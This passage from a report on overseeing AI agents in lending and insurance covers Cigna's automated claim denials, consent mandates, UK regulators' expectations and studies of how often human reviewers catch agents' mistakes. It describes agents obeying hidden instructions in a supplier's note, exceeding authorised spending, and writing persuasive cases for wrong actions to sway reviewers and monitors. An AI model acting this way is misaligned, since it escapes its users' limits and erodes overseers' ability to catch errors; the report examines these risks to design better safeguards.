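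State laws of this kind generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans. They cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own health insurance. Under federal rules, a physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the federal agency in charge told plans that they could use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A plan cannot stop paying for a patient's nursing home care on day seventeen solely because an algorithm predicts that similar patients need seventeen days.

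If the patient appeals, a different physician must reconsider the denial. If the plan still refuses, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer.

### The Cigna case

Even before SB 1120, California law reserved medical denials for clinicians, and health insurers commonly had doctors sign them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how little review those signatures could involve at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers.

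Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for the test or treatment on a bill with the code for the patient's condition. If the pair appeared on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the claim could be paid automatically. If not, the system sent the claim in a batch of proposed denials to a company doctor, who signed the batch. The patient then received a letter saying the treatment was not medically necessary.

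The reporters obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them that "we literally click and submit" and that fifty denials took ten seconds. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and months later an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary.

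Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it sped up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures, and that it could not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. These patients had indeed already had their tests, but they still had to pay for them, and a patient who has paid $350 for one test may decline the next. The tool's simplicity doesn't help Cigna's case either, because a doctor who doesn't open the file has not examined it, whether the proposed denial came from a neural network or a list of codes.

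Two California customers sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let it continue on the claim that Cigna's plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna instead left that decision to the software. At that stage a judge has to assume the customers' account is true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors worked or whether Cigna broke the law.

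If the reporting is right, a named, licensed and accountable doctor signed off on each of the 300,000 denials, and Cigna could have shown an auditor the records. A rule that only a doctor may deny a claim would therefore have changed nothing. The useful part of SB 1120 is its list of what the clinician must consider, because a regulator can check whether it was followed. For example, a doctor who never opened the patient's history can't have considered it.

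The pattern was also easy to find. The Financial Stability Board suggests in its draft that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, and a manager at Cigna could have calculated the average review time per claim in a few minutes. But Cigna was saving money on each denial and had little reason to look. The reporters found company documents in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

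### Every case, refusals only, or on appeal

A firm can have a person decide every case, only the refusals, or only the cases that are appealed. The lender's figures show what each option costs and which mistakes it leaves uncorrected.

Suppose the lender later lets its agent grant loans as well. The lender receives 500 applications a day, of which the agent would grant 400 and refuse 100. As before, 1% of the refusals are wrong, and 2% of the loans go to people who can't afford them. Each review takes ten minutes, costs £5 and catches half of the mistakes. Without advance review, one in ten refused applicants appeals, and each appeal costs £10. The results over a hundred working days are as follows.

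| Design | Cost of review | Wrong refusals left | Unaffordable loans left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A person decides every case | £250,000 | 50 | 400 |
| A person decides only refusals | £50,000 | 50 | 800 |
| A person reviews on appeal | £10,000 | At least 90 | 800 |

**Deciding every case** catches both wrong approvals and wrong denials, but it needs about twelve full-time reviewers, and most of what they read is correct. Assuming they would still catch half of the mistakes is generous. If a firm can't staff this properly, its reviewers may end up signing off on cases they haven't read, as reportedly happened at Cigna.

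**Having reviewers decide only refusals** focuses their time on the people with most to lose from a quick answer. But it leaves every wrong approval in place, so it suits medical coverage better than credit. When a health insurer wrongly approves a scan, it pays for something unnecessary, but the patient's own doctor recommended the scan and she is seldom worse off. A lender that wrongly approves a loan may put someone into debt she can't repay, and she won't complain when she receives the money.

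**Reviewing on appeal** is the cheapest option because it relies on the affected person to find the mistake. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. The plans therefore corrected about 306,000 denials, while nobody challenged about 2.8 million.

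The 82% figure covers only denials that were appealed. It can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, generalizes from appeals in this way when it alleges a 90% error rate in software that predicts how long patients need care. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. Even if only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, about 280,000 patients went without a correction, almost as many as the appeals helped.

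The lender already has a person review every refusal, and should send any appeal to a different reviewer, as Medicare Advantage plans must. For the loans it grants, it could have someone check 20 at random each day, for £100. With the same error and catch rates, the reviewer would have an 18% chance of finding an unaffordable loan on any one day, but a 98% chance over a month of twenty working days. Most of the unaffordable loans would still go out, but the lender would learn what they had in common, such as rent that the agent had missed because the applicant paid it to a flatmate. It could then hold similar applications for a person to review.

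## Getting a customer's permission for what an agent does

For some actions the lender needs the customer's own permission, which a reviewer can't give for her. How the lender gets it depends on whose agent is acting. When the lender's agent changes something on a customer's account, the lender can ask her and record her answer. When a customer uses her own agent, such as a shopping assistant that pays from her account, the lender may deal only with the software and has to find out what she allowed it to do.

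### When the lender's agent should ask again

The nurse in Leeds authorised the lender's agent to collect her card repayment each month, up to £200, so the agent doesn't need to ask every month. If she owes £230 in June, it should collect £200 and ask about the rest. It also needs her confirmation before it collects from a different bank account or pays a different debt. If the authorisation has expired or she has withdrawn it, the agent has to get a new one before it collects any more money.

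Sometimes the customer's request is all the permission the agent needs. A customer who asks for a £30 fee to be refunded to her usual card gains nothing from being asked to confirm. But a customer who asks to pay £80 a month instead of £120 may not know what the change will cost her. If she owes £2,400 at 1.5% interest a month, she will take 41 months to repay instead of 24 and pay about £340 more in interest. The lender lets its agent make this change without a reviewer's approval, but the agent should first show her the new payment, its start date, the extra months and interest, and how to change back.

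A single yes can also cover more than the customer realises. Ashurst's *DRCF* summarises a March 2026 paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work. The forum warns of "action bundling", in which an agent takes several legal and commercial steps in one flow without the customer seeing them. Suppose a customer writes "sort out my missed payment". The agent could add the missed amount to her balance, lengthen her loan and switch on automatic collection after asking only "Shall I go ahead?" The confirmation should list the three changes separately and let her refuse any of them.

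Ordinary software should produce that list from the requests the agent is about to send to its tools. If the agent writes its own summary, it may leave out a step or give the wrong amount, and the customer will have agreed to something different from what the agent does.

### Confirmation rules that predate AI agents

Lawmakers have dealt with hasty or mistaken clicks for more than twenty years, and a lender can borrow from several of their rules.

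European payment law requires banks to authenticate most online payments with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and must authenticate her again if either changes. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. The lender can apply the same principle to actions that are not payments, so that a customer who confirms £80 a month from July has not agreed to £85, or to a June start.

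Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must show a consumer the main features and total price just before she orders, and must label the order button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the order does not bind her. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking button labelled "complete booking", the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the cost obvious. The rule does not cover financial services, but the lender should still avoid labelling a button "Continue" when pressing it commits someone to three years of repayments.

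A separate EU directive on electronic commerce requires traders to let consumers find and correct typing errors before they order. Under the British version, a customer who was not given that chance can usually cancel the contract.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, contains a similar remedy designed for dealings with software agents. Suppose a borrower types $5,000 instead of $500 and a lender's agent pays out at once. She can undo the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, but she must report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the money and not have benefited from it. A lender can therefore protect itself by having its agent repeat the amount and wait for the borrower to confirm it.

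The remedy covers a mistake that a person makes when dealing with someone else's agent. It does not clearly help a customer whose own agent typed the wrong number. The wording on the order button also doesn't protect a customer when a shopping agent presses the button and no person reads the wording.

### What a customer's own agent needs from her

A customer who uses an agent to avoid confirmation screens has to make her decisions earlier. The Mills Review, which examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommended that the regulator develop a framework for these advance decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Review calls for consumers to be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". The Review found that current ways of obtaining consent depend too much on one-time approval, and that Britain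 has no standard way to delegate continuing authority across several firms.

Insurance News quotes an example in which an agent checks whether a customer is paying too much for insurance and later switches them to a better policy "within limits they have set". Those limits need to be specific enough for software to apply and for the customer to recognise later.

| Term | Too vague | Specific enough |
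|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Do my shopping" | Buy one vacuum cleaner of a named model |
| Spending limit | "Keep it cheap" | £200 in total, including delivery |
| Expiry | None | Midnight on Friday |
| Withdrawal | Delete the app | Cancel through the agent or the lender, effective at once |
| Proof | The agent's own statement | A record that the customer signed and the lender can check |

Withdrawal is the hardest term to put into practice. If a customer deletes her shopping app, the lender and the shops might not find out that she has changed her mind. The lender should check that an authorisation is still valid each time it receives a payment request. Giving authorisations a short expiry limits the damage if the lender is never told of a withdrawal.

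The law firm Reed Smith describes a similar test for firms, called "know your agent" after the identity checks banks already carry out on customers. The idea appears in a paper co-written by the FCA's head of innovation. Carolan, a partner at Reed Smith, lists the test's questions: whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that authority, what records exist of its actions, and who is liable. A well-written authorisation answers the first three but may not settle liability.

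### A £200 purchase with signed mandates

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules, with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 turns a customer's terms into *mandates*, digital records that she signs with a key stored on her device. Changing a mandate after she signs it invalidates the signature.

Suppose one of the lender's British customers wants a £230 vacuum cleaner but will pay no more than £200. She expects to be at work when the price drops. Under AP2 as Google first published it, the purchase goes like this.

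1. She tells her shopping agent the model, the £200 limit, the Friday deadline and that she must be able to return it. The agent repeats what it has understood. She checks this, unlocks her phone with a fingerprint and signs an *intent mandate*.
2. On Thursday the agent finds a shop selling the model for £185 plus £15 delivery, and shows the shop her mandate.
3. The shop prepares a cart listing the item and the £200 total, and signs it. This commits the shop to the offer for a limited time. If the shop can't tell whether the item fits her request, it can insist that she confirm the cart herself.
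4. The agent accepts the cart on the strength of the intent mandate. If she had been present, she would have seen the finished cart and signed that, creating a *cart mandate*.
5. A *payment mandate* goes to the card network and to the lender, which issued her card. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
6. The lender pays the £200, refuses, or asks her to authenticate the payment.

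If the customer later denies ordering anything, the lender and the shop can produce her signature. If the agent had paid £215 because delivery cost more, the same record would support her complaint.

The signatures can't show that the customer understood the terms or that the agent chose well. If she had asked for "a good vacuum cleaner" instead of naming a model, she and the shop could interpret the same signed words differently. The signatures would also still be valid if hidden text on a shop's website tricked the agent into buying a poor machine for £200.

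An intent mandate also fits badly with the payment authentication rule, which calls for an exact amount and a named payee. The customer signed only for up to £200 at any shop. The lender can ask her to authenticate the final cart, which interrupts her at work, or it can use one of the rule's exemptions if the payment qualifies. Addleshaw Goddard reports the Mills Review's broader finding that payment systems and rules are still based on the assumption that a person approves each payment.

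### What British regulators expect

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out its expectations for firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should plan how to recognise a customer's agent, check what the customer has consented to and what she allows it to do, and help her if something goes wrong. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls.

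The lender could easily fail at the first step, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer and can tick "I have read the terms" itself. The lender could give agents a separate login where they identify themselves and present a mandate. It could also require, for a few actions such as adding a new payee, a fingerprint check that software can't complete for the customer.

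The lender could also refuse agents altogether. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* cites The Register's reporting that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots, while Walmart admits agents through its own gateway. A ban would spare the lender the work of checking mandates. But the Mills Review, quoted by Insurance News, says well-designed agents could help people who are "less financially capable, time-poor or less confident", and those people would lose that help.

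The FCA's rules hold the lender and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid foreseeable harm and give customers the information they need. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that, for agents, this includes establishing how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given the agent. In separate guidance, the regulator suggests that consumers approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits.

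The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the regulator's supervision and its trials with firms. Discussing these examples, O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

The other digital regulators take broadly the same position. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the FCA, the CMA, the data protection regulator and Ofcom (the communications regulator), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about the firms bringing these products to market (DRCF, 2026). According to KBY Technologies, the regulators want agents to leave users in control and expect banks to keep meeting their obligations when customers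 act through an agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

The CMA's guidance to traders covers the agents that businesses themselves use. The law firm Reed Smith groups the CMA's advice under four headings: disclose the agent where this could affect a customer's choice, design it to comply with consumer law, have people review its performance, and fix problems quickly. Mondaq's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* adds that businesses should prompt their agents to obtain any consents the law requires. The guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but businesses must still comply with the consumer law behind it.

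### One broad permission or many small ones

A customer who gives her agent broad authority saves time, but she can't foresee everything it might do. If it asks about every purchase, she will soon answer without reading the requests. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. According to Burges Salmon, she also listed secure consent for "multiple transactions" among the biggest issues for regulators and industry.

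European authentication rules already contain a workable compromise for small sums. A bank may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but it must authenticate the customer again after a running total of €100 or five payments in a row, depending on which limit it uses.

A customer could set up her own agent in the same way. Suppose that in a normal month it makes 27 payments for groceries and train tickets, totalling £300, and three payments of more than £50 each. If the agent asks about every payment, she gets 30 prompts. If it asks only about payments above £50, she gets three, but a faulty agent could still make any number of £49 payments. Also capping its unapproved spending at £350 a month would limit the possible loss without adding prompts in a normal month.

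A spending limit doesn't protect customers from actions whose harm has little to do with price. An agent with a £350 allowance might cancel a customer's home insurance, which costs nothing that day, or share her medical history with a comparison site. The agent must ask her again before taking actions like these, whatever the amount involved. Permission to spend also doesn't count as explicit consent to an automated loan decision under data protection law.

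According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review raises the concern that people who repeatedly delegate financial decisions may gradually become less able to judge what an AI system recommends. A monthly summary of what the agent bought, with a button to tighten its limits, would give customers a regular reason to check its purchases, but it would not help those who have stopped opening such messages.

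### Screens that push customers to agree

A confirmation is weak evidence of permission if the firm designed the screen to get a yes. The lender might show a large green button marked "Protect my account" beside small grey text reading "No, leave me at risk", and record thousands of agreements to buy insurance that few customers wanted. Reed Smith reports that, according to the CMA's research paper on agents, autonomous systems heighten the risk of such "dark patterns".

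AI could tailor the pressure to each customer. The Mills Review warns that firms could find out which wording, framing or obstacle works best on each individual and adapt it in real time. An agent rewarded for sales might learn to mention missed payments to anxious customers and discounts to hurried ones. It would be showing screens that no manager had approved, and an auditor who tested the app might see a fair version.

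EU rules that took effect in June 2026 bar firms from using manipulative designs when they sell financial services online, including repeatedly asking customers to make a choice they have already made. The lender should therefore record a refusal as carefully as an agreement, so that its agent doesn't ask again.

The lender can test its screens by randomly showing some customers the usual screen and others a neutral one with equal buttons and plain wording. If 700 in a thousand accept on the usual screen and 400 on the neutral one, the design accounts for about 300 of the 700 acceptances. The difference alone doesn't prove manipulation, since the neutral screen might explain the product badly. The lender could ask both groups a week later what they had agreed to. If the extra 300 can't say, the lender should stop using the usual screen and offer them a way out of the agreement.

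### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

The answer is clearest when the lender's own agent exceeds its authorisation. If it collects £230 from the nurse on a £200 authorisation, the lender should return the £30 and cover any resulting overdraft charge. British and EU payment law also partly protect customers who give vague authorisations. A customer who lets a business collect payments without fixing the amount can generally ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if the business takes more than she could reasonably have expected.

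A customer will usually bear the loss when her own agent stays within its limits but chooses badly. Even if the £200 vacuum cleaner turns out to be too heavy for her, the agent did what she authorised. She can still cancel within 14 days, as British and EU law allow for most goods bought online, though she may have to pay the return postage.

Liability is hard to settle when a customer authorises her agent to spend £200 and it spends £260. In Britain, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears no more than £35 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The customer will argue that she never authorised £260. The bank may reply that she gave the software the means to pay and should be responsible for its mistakes. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Mills Review lists clear liability among six building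 blocks for agentic finance that do not yet fully exist.

Who bears the loss should depend heavily on what the lender could see. If it received a mandate with a £200 limit and paid £260 anyway, it could easily have prevented the loss and has a weak case for charging the customer. If the limit existed only in the agent's settings and the agent used a stored card number, the lender saw an ordinary card payment. The company that supplied the agent could have enforced the limit, so it is the better candidate to bear the loss.

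The customer should not have to wait while the two companies argue. The lender could refund her first, then recover the money from the agent's supplier under a contract signed before the lender accepted the agent's payments. But lenders who expect to pay for other companies' mistakes may turn agents away. The Mills Review expects firms to require human approval if nobody settles who is liable, and the customer would then have to confirm every purchase herself again.

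## Designing the request and the reviewer's job

The lender's approval step for account freezes is worthwhile only if reviewers stop at least a third of the mistaken freezes. The lender can raise that share by choosing carefully who reviews requests, how many each person reviews and what information each request includes. Experiments suggest that without this care, the share can be very low.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

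Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how people answer an agent's requests. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which can ask permission before it runs a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

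The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check let through. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests.

That fall looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must answer many requests. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they had little reason to be tired. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have trusted the agent without checking, which is called automation bias. Only limiting the number of requests would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

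The lender should not assume that its own reviewers will catch 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result when it made the automated check the default for most customers. The testers were programming outside their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A fraud analyst who has to explain a customer's missed rent may check more carefully, but she may also grow careless after months of the same work. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth request, part of the fall in the catch rate reflects which people got that far. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

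Anthropic also reports that its customers reject 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task. People may well read plans more carefully, since a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns a task the user has just described. But these rates don't measure how often users catch mistakes. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and a careful user would approve nearly all single actions because most are harmless. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to plant the same mistake in a plan and in a single request.

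### Warnings and alerts before AI agents

People often ignored warnings and permission requests before they had AI agents to supervise. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of phone users in its study paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. A warning's design affects how often people ignore it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's.

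Hospitals had the same trouble with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were right because the alert did not matter for that patient, but each irrelevant alert made the next one easier to dismiss. Similarly, the lender's fraud analysts learn to press "approve" because 97% of the agent's proposed freezes are correct.

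Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. They could all read a mammogram without help, and reading 50 isn't exhausting, so the drop reflects automation bias more than fatigue.

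Doctors may be less suggestible at work than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

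### Reviewing decisions about people

People who review loan or job applications have their own preferences, which can interact with bias in the software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some decided without AI, while others saw grades from an AI system that either ignored gender and nationality or used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of system had produced them.

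The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair system, and took on some of the discriminatory system's bias, favouring men when they used it. But even when a system graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion.

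Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much more obedience in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI, but followed a severely biased system's recommendations about 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, as the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains, so participants had little else on which to base their choices. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in income, education and interview score, which gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the system.

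This may explain why the results differ, but the experiments also varied in other ways. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies so far have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions. If the explanation is right, a lending reviewer who sees only a score and two buttons will tend to agree with the score.

### Supervising an agent

Experiments with agents have produced higher catch rates than Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. That figure rises to about 68% without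 the agent's call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed and few people would mind. They spent an average of eight seconds on each decision.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly after searching the web. Half of its answers were wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

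| Study | Reviewers | Share of cases that were bad | Share of bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One request per session | 14% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology staff | Half | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a basic request | Half | 45% |

Reviewers did worst where bad cases were rarest. The tasks in this table differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but research on visual search also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

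The lender's agent proposes about 1.2 mistaken freezes among 40 a day. If two analysts share the work, each sees one roughly every other day. That puts them closer to Anthropic's testers than to the volunteers who saw a bad request every other time.

### Approving a plan or each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gives reason for caution about plan approval, even though Anthropic's usage figures make it look attractive. In this experiment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. Between 73% and 97% of people trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and how involved they were. Letting people edit the plans did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality because some people spoiled correct plans.

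Plan review and step-by-step approval each caught mistakes that the other could not. One plan combined two currency trades in a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded at that task without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% succeeded after editing it. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that ignored the user's wishes. About 5% of people got the right result when the agent ran unattended, and over 20% did when they approved each step. The agent used a model from 2023, so a current one would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewing a plan still can't catch mistakes the agent makes later while carrying it out.

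A firm can also put a few checks between the first step and the last. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for placing them that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. In the paper's experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks. The formula minimises time rather than harm, but the same reasoning suits the lender's loan refusals, where a reviewer could confirm the applicant's income before the agent calculates a score.

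A plan is easiest to approve when it has firm limits that software can enforce. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A scientist approves a card listing the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections. Software then checks every step against those terms, and the scientist does not have to approve again. If the scientist refuses, the plan remains a draft that the agent can revise.

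The lender could do this when one fraud affects many customers. An analyst might approve freezing any account that pays a particular recipient today, up to 15 accounts, and the system would hold the sixteenth for her. But she would not have considered each customer's case, so under the British regulator's draft test the lender would have to treat those freezes as solely automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards. Most of its 40 daily freezes are unrelated, so each of those needs its own request.

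### What a request needs to show

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and nothing about the file name looks wrong.

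The 80 volunteers saw one of four versions of such requests, with 20 people for each version.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
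| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking the facts to a consequence, such as "this file contains the full invoice details", seemed to help further, but the difference from the log could be chance. Hossain and colleagues estimate that difference at between 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals and 4 more. Linking did not help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers using either the log or the linked version approved 7 of 30 such requests.

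Better-informed reviewers also refused more harmless requests, 14% instead of 8%. Similar refusals could be expensive for the lender, because each correct freeze prevents £400 of fraud losses. If its analysts changed in the same way as the volunteers, they would save about £5.50 per freeze request by catching more mistakes, but lose about £23 by refusing more correct freezes. The lender shouldn't rely on percentages from an experiment with volunteers, but it should give analysts who have doubts a middle option between freezing the whole account and doing nothing.

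### Source facts or the agent's summary

An agent can write a persuasive case for a wrong action. It might argue, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check for this reason. The check performed worse when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and tool results.

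People can be misled in the same way. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed an agent's log that said it had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two. The researchers later built a screen that listed each task's requirements, with a green tick beside those the agent judged it had met. The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so they repeated its mistakes.

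Judging by the reported averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. They did so faster with the new one, in 230 seconds instead of 271. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With only 12 participants, these figures are rough, but a lender that judged its review screen by speed and staff confidence would have chosen the new one.

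A reviewer can't read a year of bank transactions for every loan refusal, so she needs a summary. As with a customer's confirmation screen, ordinary software should supply the facts. Each fact should link to its source in the lender's records, with the agent's comments shown separately below. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI system when its output is hard to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. A link that opens the nurse's payslip at the line showing her income is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph about why the agent trusts its figure.

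### Rewriting a request to freeze an account

Suppose the agent proposes to freeze a customer's account at 14:10. The left column shows a request that a developer might write in an afternoon.

| Poor request | Better request | Source of the better line |
|---|---|---|
| Action: account_control.freeze | Stop all payments into and out of this account until an analyst lifts the freeze. | The agent's request to the tool |
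| Account: 88214471 | Account ending 4471. A fraud alert identified it. The customer has not reported a problem. | Alert and customer record |
| Category: fraud | Our rule: freeze only if two separate signs suggest that someone else controls the account. | The lender's policy |
| Large payment to new payee | £900 will leave at 14:30 for a payee added at 14:02. Her largest earlier payment to a new payee was £120. | Payment records |
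| Login from unknown device | She logged in from a new phone. On Monday she told us that her old one had broken, and the agent removed it from her account. | Login records and action log |
| Confidence: high | Of the last 100 freezes proposed on similar signs, three were mistakes. | Results of past freezes |
| (nothing) | If this is a mistake, her rent of £850 will fail at 06:00 tomorrow. | Scheduled payments |
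| (nothing) | Not known: whether she recognises the payee. Nobody has called her. | Contact log |
| Freezing will protect the customer. | Agent's comment: this resembles an account takeover. | The agent |
| Approve / Reject | Freeze / Block new payees and call her / Let the payment go / Pass to a senior analyst | The lender's policy |
| (no deadline) | Answer by 14:25. After that, the system will block payments to new payees and alert the duty manager. | The lender's policy |

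Everything in the poor request is true, except perhaps the claim that freezing will protect the customer. The payment is large and the phone is new. But the better request connects the new phone to the agent's own change on Monday, which leaves only one sign of fraud when the lender's rule requires two. She may be paying a deposit on a new flat. An analyst who sees this will probably block new payees and call the customer, which the analyst could not have chosen from the poor request.

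The line about the alert matters because agents sometimes pick the wrong target. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. An analyst who knows where the account number came from can check that it is the right one.

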